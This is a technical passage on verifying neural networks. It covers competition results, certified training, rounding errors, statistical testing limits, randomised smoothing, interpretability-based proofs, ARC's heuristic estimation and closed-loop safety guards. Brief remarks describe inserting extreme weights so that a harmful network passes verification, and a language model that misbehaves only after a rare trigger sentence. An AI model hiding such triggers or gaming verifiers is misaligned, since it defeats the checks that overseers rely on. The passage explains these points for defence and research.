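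The number of ReLUs matters less than the region of inputs the precondition allows. Some VGG16 queries allow only one pixel to change, and if the change is small enough, nearly every ReLU stays on or stays off across the whole region. The size of the network then mainly affects how much time and memory each round of computing bounds needs.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. If a value z is always positive, ReLU(z) is z, and the verifier doesn't need to split. But z can also be written as ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c, and for a suitable c both ReLUs are undecided. Relusplitter is a tool that makes changes with this effect to produce harder test cases. On the resulting set of original and altered networks, alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 120 queries, while a deliberately simple verifier without branching settled 43%.

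### Training networks to be provable

How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights, so one can train a network to make proofs about it easier. *Certified training* takes a small box of inputs around each training picture and uses interval bounds to compute a range for each of the network's scores. It then computes the loss from the worst case, using the lowest score in the range for the right answer and the highest for each wrong one. Reducing this loss moves the weights towards values that keep the bounds tight.

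Interval bounds exaggerate the real worst case, so training on them alone costs a lot of accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP therefore mixes this loss with the loss on pictures that an attack program has altered to fool the network. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used it to train six networks that he describes as state of the art. He tested them on small colour photographs and gave alpha-beta-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures per network. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. These are four of the six results:

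| Photographs | Largest change, in brightness levels out of 255 | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Good ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Guaranteeing the answer against changes of two brightness levels, which people can hardly see, lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the guarantee still covers only two thirds of the pictures. When the guarantee is for changes of eight levels, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered pictures, an error rate few people would accept for recognising pedestrians.

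Verifier timeouts may account for part of the gap. For changes of two levels, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but also more than twice as many timeouts. If the property held in every check that timed out, certified accuracy would rise to 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network may be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to show whether it is. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out.

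### Attention

Attention makes transformers, the family of networks that includes language models, harder to verify than other networks of the same size. For each piece of a text or picture, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one piece's query with another's key to get a score. The *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The network then uses these weights to average the values.

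A ReLU network multiplies varying values only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies varying values by each other, and linear bounds approximate such products badly. For example, if q and k both range from −1 to 1, their product is 1 at q = k = 1 and at q = k = −1. Any linear upper bound must therefore be at least 1 at the midpoint, q = k = 0, where the actual product is 0.

Softmax also loses precision. Suppose there are two scores, each between −1 and 1. Either weight can then be anything from about 0.12 to 0.88. If both values being averaged are 10, the weighted average is always 10, since the weights add up to 1. Interval bounds treat the weights as independent, so they put the result somewhere between about 2.4 and 17.6. Better methods keep some of the connection between the weights, but errors still build up from layer to layer.

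Splitting also helps less with products and exponentials than with ReLUs. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input, but a product or an exponential stays curved however finely the verifier divides its range, so each split only reduces the approximation error. A verifier that relies on such splits may never settle a query that the network satisfies or violates by a very small margin.

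### The transformers that verifiers have handled

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Their designers simplified them for verification. Normal transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer by an amount that depends on the input. The designers replaced it with a version that uses fixed numbers after training, which makes it linear. Even so, alpha-beta-CROWN could settle only 123 of 200 queries about changes of a single brightness level.

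Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but this result may be unreliable. The proposers had removed nearly all pictures with known counterexamples, so this set would rarely expose a tool that reports false properties as proved. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

Verifiers can handle larger networks with transformer parts if very few inputs vary. One benchmark set contains image generators of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some based on vision transformers. Each query varies only five numbers, such as the distance at which a car should appear. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries.

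The sentence classifiers show how researchers have got round the difficulty for text. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, reduced to 30 for the competition. A network with 128 ReLUs then decides, for instance, whether the sentence asks a chatbot if it is human. The proposers generated rewordings of each question, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists, and asked whether the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It did in 418 of the 1,080 cases. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers. Another rewording may also fall outside the box, and many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

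Researchers have started to extend these methods to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has an appendix on verifying language models at scale, which encloses each layer's output in a zonotope. It notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness because the problem is so hard. The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on zonotopes for GPT models, under the name ZonoGPT.

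Some open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters, around 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. The ratio is only a rough measure of how much harder they are to verify, for the same reason that VGG16 was easier than its size suggests. Many language models contain no ReLUs to count. The number of curved operations also grows with the length of the text, because every piece passes through every layer and attention compares pairs of pieces. Verifying a model on a thousand-word prompt is therefore harder than on a ten-word one, even though the parameters are the same.

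### Generating text piece by piece

A proof about one run of a language model covers only the next piece of text. Ordinary code runs the model in a loop to produce a whole answer, so the verifier needs either a loop invariant or a limit on the number of passes. A limit is easy to impose, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 pieces.

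If the code always picks the highest-scoring piece of text, and the bounds show that this is always the same piece, the verifier can add it and continue. If either of two pieces could score highest, the verifier must follow both, and each leads to a different text with its own bounds. When the code picks at random, as it usually does, nearly every piece is possible at every step. The postcondition must then either hold for every possible answer or state a limit on the probability of a bad one.

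### Rounding errors

All the proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The following small network shows what can go wrong:

```
h := max(0, x + 16777216)
y := h - 16777216
```

In exact arithmetic, y equals x whenever x is positive. The triple with the precondition 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition y ≥ 0.5 is therefore true, and a sound verifier for real numbers will prove it. Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 binary digits of precision. After 16,777,216, which is 2^24, the next number the format can represent is 16,777,218. For every x up to 1, the result of the first line rounds to 16,777,216, so the network outputs 0.

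Training rarely produces such extreme numbers, but someone who wanted a harmful network to pass verification could insert them. Much smaller errors also matter when two scores are nearly equal. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard, who showed in 2020 that numerical errors can be exploited to refute robustness claims. It also cites Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for a network that uses real-number arithmetic but unsound for the floating-point network that people deploy.

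The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit arithmetic, (−2^24 + 2^24) + 1 is 1, but −2^24 + (2^24 + 1) is 0. Different processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights and input can give different outputs on two machines. A proof that takes rounding into account must either specify the order or allow for every possible order.

The verifier also rounds. LeCates and Wu say that Luna, like other leading tools, guarantees its bounds only up to floating-point rounding. A more careful tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim floating-point soundness only when the tool runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

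The competition had to deal with this when judging counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted inputs that lay slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software.

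### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy for faulty verifiers, already available for SMT solvers, is a certificate that a simpler program can check. For the two-ReLU network, the certificate would list the two cases and give a short argument for each. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the output y is x1 − x2. Adding the conditions x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives x1 − x2 ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption that y > 1. The checker only needs to add the inequalities, using exact fractions, and confirm that the cases cover every input.

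Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, but they can become very long because they must account for every branch of the search. The competition does not yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal, so a user normally has to trust the verifier. A proof over exact numbers also does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

George and colleagues built TorchLean to close more of these gaps inside the proof assistant Lean. Developers usually write a network in one framework, export it to a standard format and give the exported file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the network slightly, for example in how it pads the edges of an image or which parts of a text its attention mechanism can use. The verifier may then prove a property of a network that differs from the one in use.

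TorchLean defines a network in Lean and uses that definition as the reference for both running and verifying it. The same definition can use real numbers for mathematical proofs, 32-bit floating-point numbers to model the machine's arithmetic, or intervals to compute bounds. Outside verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN can do the computationally intensive search, and Lean checks the certificates they return. TorchLean also formally defines attention and the faster methods that real systems use to compute it.

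The proofs do not cover the GPU code that makes large networks fast enough to use. TorchLean marks this code as an external component, so a user can see that the guarantee depends on it. To avoid assuming that the code is correct, somebody would have to verify the GPU programs themselves, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for the machine instructions of xv6, and would first need an accurate formal description of the GPU.

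## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The two-ReLU network can output more than 0.9 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1. But if all pairs of inputs in that range are equally likely, the output stays at or below 0.9 with probability 99%. It exceeds 0.9 only when the inputs differ by more than 0.9, and those pairs fill two triangles at opposite corners of the square of possible inputs, with a combined area of 0.01.

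A probabilistic claim can be true when the corresponding Hoare triple is false, because it allows some failures. It doesn't identify the inputs that cause them. Such a claim often takes little computation to support, because the time needed to run a network on random inputs doesn't depend on how many ReLUs a verifier would have to split. However, its precondition must also specify how often each input occurs, and this assumption may be wrong.

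### Programs that flip coins

Hoare logic can handle probabilistic guarantees if we replace its true-or-false assertions with functions that give each program state a number. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020) credits this step to Dexter Kozen, who took it in the 1980s. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan later named these functions *expectations* and developed a calculus that includes Dijkstra's weakest preconditions as a special case.

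An assertion in square brackets stands for 1 in the states where it is true and 0 elsewhere. The *weakest preexpectation* wp(C, f) is the average value of f after C has run, for each starting state. If f is a bracketed assertion, this average is the probability that C ends in a state where the assertion is true. Assignments and sequences work as they did for Dijkstra. Write C₁ [p] C₂ for a command that runs C₁ with probability p and C₂ otherwise. Its rule is a weighted average, as *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes:

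wp(C₁ [p] C₂, f) = p × wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) × wp(C₂, f)

This program flips a fair coin twice and counts the heads:

```
x := 1      [1/2]  x := 0;
x := x + 1  [1/2]  skip
```

We can find the probability of at least one head by working backwards from [x ≥ 1]. Before the second flip, the average is ½[x + 1 ≥ 1] + ½[x ≥ 1]. Substituting x = 1 gives ½ + ½ = 1, and x = 0 gives ½ + 0 = ½. Averaging these two values over the first flip gives a probability of ¾. Starting from x instead of [x ≥ 1] gives the average number of heads, which is 1.

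Loops again need an invariant. Suppose a program flips a coin until it gets heads and counts the flips in n. One possible run never ends, so the program isn't totally correct in the strict sense, but that run has probability zero. The invariant can be n + 2 until the coin shows heads, and n afterwards. The next flip changes its value from n + 2 to n + 1 if the coin shows heads or n + 3 if it shows tails, with equal chances, so the average stays the same. Since n starts at 0, the invariant starts at 2, which proves that the program needs at most two flips on average.

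The same argument doesn't work for lower bounds. A quantity equal to n + 2 + 2ⁿ before heads and n afterwards also keeps the same average from one flip to the next. It starts at 3, so the argument would wrongly show that the program needs at least three flips on average. Lower bounds therefore require extra conditions, which are the subject of *Aiming Low Is Harder* (2019).

The calculus can also include choices with no known probability, such as an opponent's. The cautious rule takes the minimum over the opponent's options. Suppose a coin sets x to 0 or 1, an opponent sets y to 0 or 1, and we want x = y. If the opponent chooses first, the probability that x = y is ½ whatever the choice. If the opponent chooses after seeing the coin, the minimum is 0. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) extends the calculus to handle several goals at once and takes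 the maximum, which suits choices made in the program's favour.

In principle, the calculus covers a language model that picks each piece of text at random, using probabilities from the network. But there are far too many possible answers to calculate the probability of a bad one exactly, so in practice people estimate it by running the model.

### Testing without failures

Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability p, and n independent tests find no failure. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such a clean run would be very unlikely, so we can rule out every p for which its chance is below 5%. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives

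p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A thousand clean tests therefore limit the failure rate to about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the testing procedure. If the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would be free of failures.

To show that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, one needs about three billion tests without a failure, which takes 95 years at one test a second. If the requirement is one failure per billion hours of operation, the test must run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot practically establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of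 Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests but also mentions this difficulty.

A single failure during testing makes such a guarantee harder to obtain. Littlewood and Wright ask how long the next test of safety-critical software must be after a failure ends the previous one. Developers of such software normally have to remove every fault they find. With a neural network, they usually do this by training it further, which can change every weight, so the tests it passed earlier were tests of a different program.

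A person or program must also recognise the failures. If a second language model judges the answers and independently misses each failure with probability 10%, the limit rises slightly, to about 3.3/n. But if the model misses every failure of some kind, the test gives no limit on how often that kind occurs.

### Changed inputs and adversaries

The 3/n limit holds only if inputs occur as often in use as they did in the tests. The two-ReLU network exceeds 0.9 on 1% of inputs when all inputs are equally likely. If its users supply only first inputs above 0.9 and second inputs below 0.1, the output exceeds 0.9 half the time. An adversary who supplies 1 and 0 every time raises the failure rate to 100%.

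If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of k. With k = 100, a million tests without a failure still limit the rate to about 0.03%. But k is hard to know for real users, and an adversary who knows the network's weaknesses can make it enormous by choosing inputs that exploit them. For example, a language model might behave badly only after a particular sentence that random testing would produce once in 10^30 prompts. No feasible number of random tests would find the sentence, but anyone who learned it could use it in every prompt.

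### Randomised smoothing

A defender can keep a probabilistic guarantee against an adversary by supplying the randomness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned any image classifier f into a *smoothed classifier* g. For a picture x, g returns the answer f is most likely to give when random noise is added to every brightness value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

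Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most common one. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every picture within a distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

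Suppose that f answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker shifts x by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with x but still overlaps the old cloud. The share of "cat" falls most, to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), if all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share to 61% in this worst case, so "cat" is still the most common answer. The share reaches 50% at a shift of 0.64. This argument doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size.

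Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas the verifiers usually limited the largest single change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 can change 100 values by 0.064 each, about 16 of the usual 255 levels. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a typical colour photograph equally can change each by less than half a level.

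Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the certificate depends on sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then on 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A. They used 1 minus that limit for p_B. The program abstained if the limit was not above ½. They allowed each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for p_A is 99.993%, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

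They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using ResNet-50, a standard large network at the time. At a radius of 0.5, g gave the right answer with a certificate for 49% of a sample of 500 pictures. At a radius of 3, this fell to 12%. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Without any attack, the classifier for radius 0.5 was right on 67% of the pictures, and the one for radius 3 was right on 44%.

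The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. A tiny change may still make f misclassify a picture, so the guarantee is useful only to someone who deploys g and runs f many times for each picture. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the pictures. An attacker can also make it abstain more often by choosing a change just inside the certified radius. The certificate also has the usual limits of a local robustness proof.

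### Compact proofs from a network's mechanism

Smoothing uses only the network's inputs and outputs. If researchers can work out how a network computes its answers, they may be able to prove facts about its average performance without running every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

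Running the model on every possible input proves that its average accuracy is 99.92%, but takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined the model's weights. They found that the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

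Attention forms weighted averages, so an input with four different numbers can be reduced to simpler ones. For example, the network is right on the input 5, 9, 20, 7 if it is right on every input whose largest number is 20, whose last number is 7, and whose other places are filled from 20, 7 and either 5 or 9 but not both. The proof therefore needs to check only about 64³ combinations. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% and needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer.

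Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst case for them. One needs about 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70%, and some cruder versions guarantee almost nothing. The guarantees are weak mainly because of small errors with no known pattern. If 1,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their total is typically about 0.3, but it could be 10, and a proof must allow for 10 unless it shows why the signs don't all match. The errors then grow from one step of the calculation to the next.

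Ten thousand random tests would estimate these transformers' accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, far more tightly than the short proofs do, but the proofs' bounds are certain. The proofs can also be used to grade explanations, because a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a higher guarantee. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) graded explanations this way for networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects. Its new explanation gave higher guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations had.

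In these projects, people had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate this in principle. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another network's internal values as combinations of simpler features. A general procedure could turn that description into a proof for any network that has a crosscoder. Errors arise when several features affect the same unit, and the paper derives a measure of this interaction. Researchers have not yet produced a useful guarantee of this kind for a large language model.

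### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggested that replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of the typical case might be a way to deal with the unexplained errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has worked on such estimates since *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). In a *heuristic argument*, one assumes that quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then revises the estimate.

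Suppose the two-ReLU network's inputs, x1 and x2, are independent standard normal variables. One unit receives x1 − x2 and the other x2 − x1, so each is positive half the time, but they are never positive together. An estimate that treats the units as independent puts the probability that both are positive at ¼. Learning how the units are related lowers that estimate to 0, whereas a proof never needs revising when new facts come in.

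The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But if the same inputs trigger all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

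The most developed result is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Without running the network on any input, their method calculates the mean and variance of every value in the first layer, along with measures of how the values vary together, and uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. A weighted sum of hundreds of nearly unrelated values is close to normally distributed, so a few corrections for the remaining difference are enough.

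On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units (about 330,000 weights), the best versions of the method matched the accuracy of sampling with 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, they needed about a thousand times fewer, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always find no such events.

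These savings are in arithmetic operations, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling. The theoretical guarantee also covers only the average error over random weights, so the estimate for one particular network could be badly wrong. The 3/n limit, in contrast, holds for any network, trained or not, provided the tests match how the network will be used.

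### Extending the estimates to trained networks

Training makes some combinations of values matter far more than they would by chance, and a method designed for random weights may leave them out. ARC hopes that a program could record this structure as it appears during training and pass it to the estimator. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the weights after that layer are trained.

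The case for expecting more depends on the conjecture that a good enough explanation always lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that if a network's average output differs from the simple estimate by more than chance allows, something in the network's structure must cause the difference, and an explanation can describe it. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), which gives one researcher's view, concedes that ARC has no clear definition of the kind of estimate it wants and does not fully understand even one non-trivial case where an estimator needs such an explanation.

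The same post raises a difficulty from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its text reveals no more than running it would. Studying weights scrambled this way would be hopeless, which is one reason ARC wants to observe the training itself. Real inputs are another problem, since no formula describes what people will ask a language model. ARC would accept learning the distribution of requests from samples, because nobody has optimised the requests to deceive, but would still analyse the network from its weights.

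In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says it is very likely that every behaviour of a network has an explanation. But he thinks it less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

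## Proving properties of a system that contains a network

Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the whole car instead of the network inside it, because a requirement such as "the car doesn't drive into the obstacle" is a simple condition on positions and speeds. If a small piece of ordinary code sits between the network and the brakes, one can prove such a condition without knowing the network's weights.

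### A braking guard

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and every 0.1 s a network chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its brakes can always slow it at 5 m/s². Before each command takes effect, a *guard* checks whether the car could still stop in time after another 0.1 s under the network's control.

In the worst case, the network commands full acceleration. The car then travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m during the period and ends it at 20.2 m/s. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, or 40.80 m when v is 20.2 m/s. The guard therefore allows the command only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away (2.01 m plus 40.80 m). Otherwise it overrides the network and brakes fully.

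For a distance d, a speed v, a period T, a greatest acceleration A and a braking rate B, the guard's test is

d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The car's software repeats this test in a loop that never ends, so any postcondition of the loop would hold vacuously. The guarantee comes from the loop invariant d ≥ v²/(2B), which means that the car can still stop in time. The precondition is that this is true at the start. Each pass preserves it:

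- If the guard lets the command through, the car travels at most vT + ½AT² and its new speed is at most v + AT. According to the test, at least (v + AT)²/(2B) then remains, which is enough to stop from the new speed.
- If the guard brakes, the car travels vT − ½BT² and slows to v − BT. Its stopping distance falls from v²/(2B) to (v − BT)²/(2B). The difference is vT − ½BT², exactly the distance it has travelled, so what remains is still enough. (A car that comes to rest before the period is over has used only v²/(2B), which the invariant says was available.)

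At worst, the car comes to rest just touching the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle is 42.9 m away and the network wrongly commands full acceleration. The guard allows it, and 0.1 s later the car is 40.89 m away and moving at 20.2 m/s. The test requires 43.65 m at that speed, so the guard brakes and the car stops 9 cm short of the obstacle.

The proof's only assumption about the network is that its command lies between −5 and 2 m/s², and the guard can enforce this range too. The proof therefore holds for a network with any number of parameters, and still holds after the network is retrained. But it doesn't show that the car drives well. If the network always commanded full acceleration, the car would accelerate towards every obstacle and brake hard at the last moment.

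### What the guard assumes

The proof assumes that the obstacle stays still, that the brakes achieve 5 m/s², and that no period lasts longer than 0.1 s. Engineers can measure the brakes on wet roads and choose a lower value of B. On ice with B = 1, the car would need 200 m to stop from 20 m/s.

The guard also needs the correct distance. A radar measures distance fairly directly, but if the car has only a camera, another network has to estimate d from the picture. Suppose its estimate is 43 m when the obstacle is 39 m away. The guard allows full acceleration, and after 0.1 s the car is 36.99 m away at 20.2 m/s and needs 40.80 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

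If the estimate were never more than 5 m too high, the guard could subtract 5 m from every reading, and the proof would hold again. But someone would have to prove that bound for every picture of every obstacle, and no fixed margin is enough if the network that estimates distance misses an obstacle completely. With the guard, the proof no longer depends on the driving network, but it still needs a formula for which pictures show an obstacle 39 m away. Nobody has that formula, just as nobody has one for which pictures show a pedestrian.

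### Reachability analysis

Full braking is a safe response to an obstacle but not to a crosswind, where the car has to keep steering. When no simple fallback is safe, the proof must use facts about the network. *Closed-loop verification* covers the network, the surrounding software and the physics together as they affect one another over time.

One method is *reachability analysis*. A tool starts from a set of possible states, computes bounds on the network's outputs for that set, and uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats the process from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the steps computed.

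The bounds loosen from step to step for the same reason that interval bounds loosen from layer to layer. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, with x between −1 and 1, and each step the network moves it by −x/2. The distance halves every time. A tool that uses plain intervals doesn't track how the correction depends on x, so it adds the range −0.5 to 0.5 to the range −1 to 1 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its bounds allow the car to be up to 58 m from the centre, when the real distance is at most a millimetre. Better tools track the dependence on x, but some error remains and accumulates. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantees from such tools usually cover only a limited time, and that the tools slow down rapidly as that time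 or the system's complexity grows.

### A car in a crosswind

An invariant removes the time limit, as it does for a loop. The running example in the paper by Daggitt and colleagues is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. Let p be the car's distance from the centre line, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed. A sensor measures p with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind changes by at most 1 per step. The network c receives the new sensor reading s′ and the previous one s, and outputs a change in velocity. In each step, with primes marking the new values,

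- w′ = w + change in wind
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + sensor error
- v′ = v + c(s′, s)

The car must always stay within 3 units of the centre line. A suitable invariant is |p + v + w| < 2, where p + v + w is the car's next position if the wind doesn't change. A change in the wind can shift this position by at most 1, so the actual next position p′ satisfies |p′| < 3 and the car is still on the road.

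To show that the invariant survives the step, we need p′ + v′ + w′ to be between −2 and 2 as well. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this sum equals 2p′ − p + c(s′, s). The network receives sensor readings instead of true positions, and replacing 2p′ − p with 2s′ − s changes the sum by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The invariant therefore holds if the network satisfies

|c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever s′ and s are between −3.25 and 3.25

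The ideal output is s − 2s′, which equals −s′ − (s′ − s). It corrects the car's offset from the centre and its latest drift. The network's output may differ from this value by up to 1.25.

That condition is a property of a small network with two inputs and doesn't involve wind or time. A verifier such as Marabou can check it. The rest of the proof is an induction that a proof assistant can check without using the network's weights. Like a procedure's contract, the condition lets anyone replace the network and redo only the network's part of the proof.

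### Joining the two proofs

Daggitt and colleagues know of only one earlier attempt to combine proofs in this way, and it joined the two halves on paper, so a mistake in copying the condition from one tool to the other could have gone unnoticed. Their language, Vehicle, generates both the query for the network verifier and the statement for the proof assistant from a single specification. It now exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda, and they proved the crosswind theorem in all four.

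The choice of proof assistant matters because the surrounding system may need advanced mathematics. Agda's standard library has no standard version of the real numbers, so Vehicle has to use fractions in Agda. Rocq has a large calculus library, which Daggitt and colleagues used in a proof about a medical device whose network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The network's five inputs are the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration depends on all the earlier doses and changes continuously, so the proof requires derivatives and exponentials. It takes about 1,200 lines and covers an unlimited period of treatment. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first result of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. The training data were simulated, and the proof does not address the medical question of whether the equations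 describe real patients.

The proof assistant doesn't check that the network meets its condition. In Rocq, for example, the condition is stated as an axiom, so the proof relies on Marabou and Vehicle's compiler being correct. Putting the network itself into the proof assistant would avoid this, but earlier attempts became too slow and supported only three kinds of operation, compared with about 3,500 in PyTorch, a common framework for building networks.

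### Learned barrier and Lyapunov functions

The invariant for the crosswind car took some insight to find. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to find one. A *barrier function* h gives every state a number and must meet three conditions:

- h ≤ 0 in every starting state;
- h > 0 in every unsafe state;
- no step leads from a state with h ≤ 0 to one with h > 0.

The assertion h ≤ 0 is then an invariant that excludes all unsafe states. For the braking car, v²/(2B) − d is a barrier function.

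A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at each step. Turing's method for proving that a routine stops also uses a falling quantity, but an integer can't fall forever without going below zero, whereas V can halve forever and stay positive. A proof that the system gets close to the target by a certain time therefore also needs a minimum rate, such as V falling by at least a tenth of its value at each step.

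In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The training program penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions in a sample of states. A solver then searches the whole region for violations, and the training program adds any states it finds to the sample. If the solver proves there are no violations, the function is a valid proof regardless of how it was trained. CompCert likewise checks the result of its register allocation, regardless of how the allocator produced it.

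The solver's task is harder than verifying the controller alone, because the formula it checks contains the controller, the physics and the Lyapunov function. The formula also has to exclude a small region around the target, where V falls by amounts too small to distinguish from numerical error. Many published examples have only a few state variables, such as a pendulum's angle and speed.

### TaxiNet and the camera

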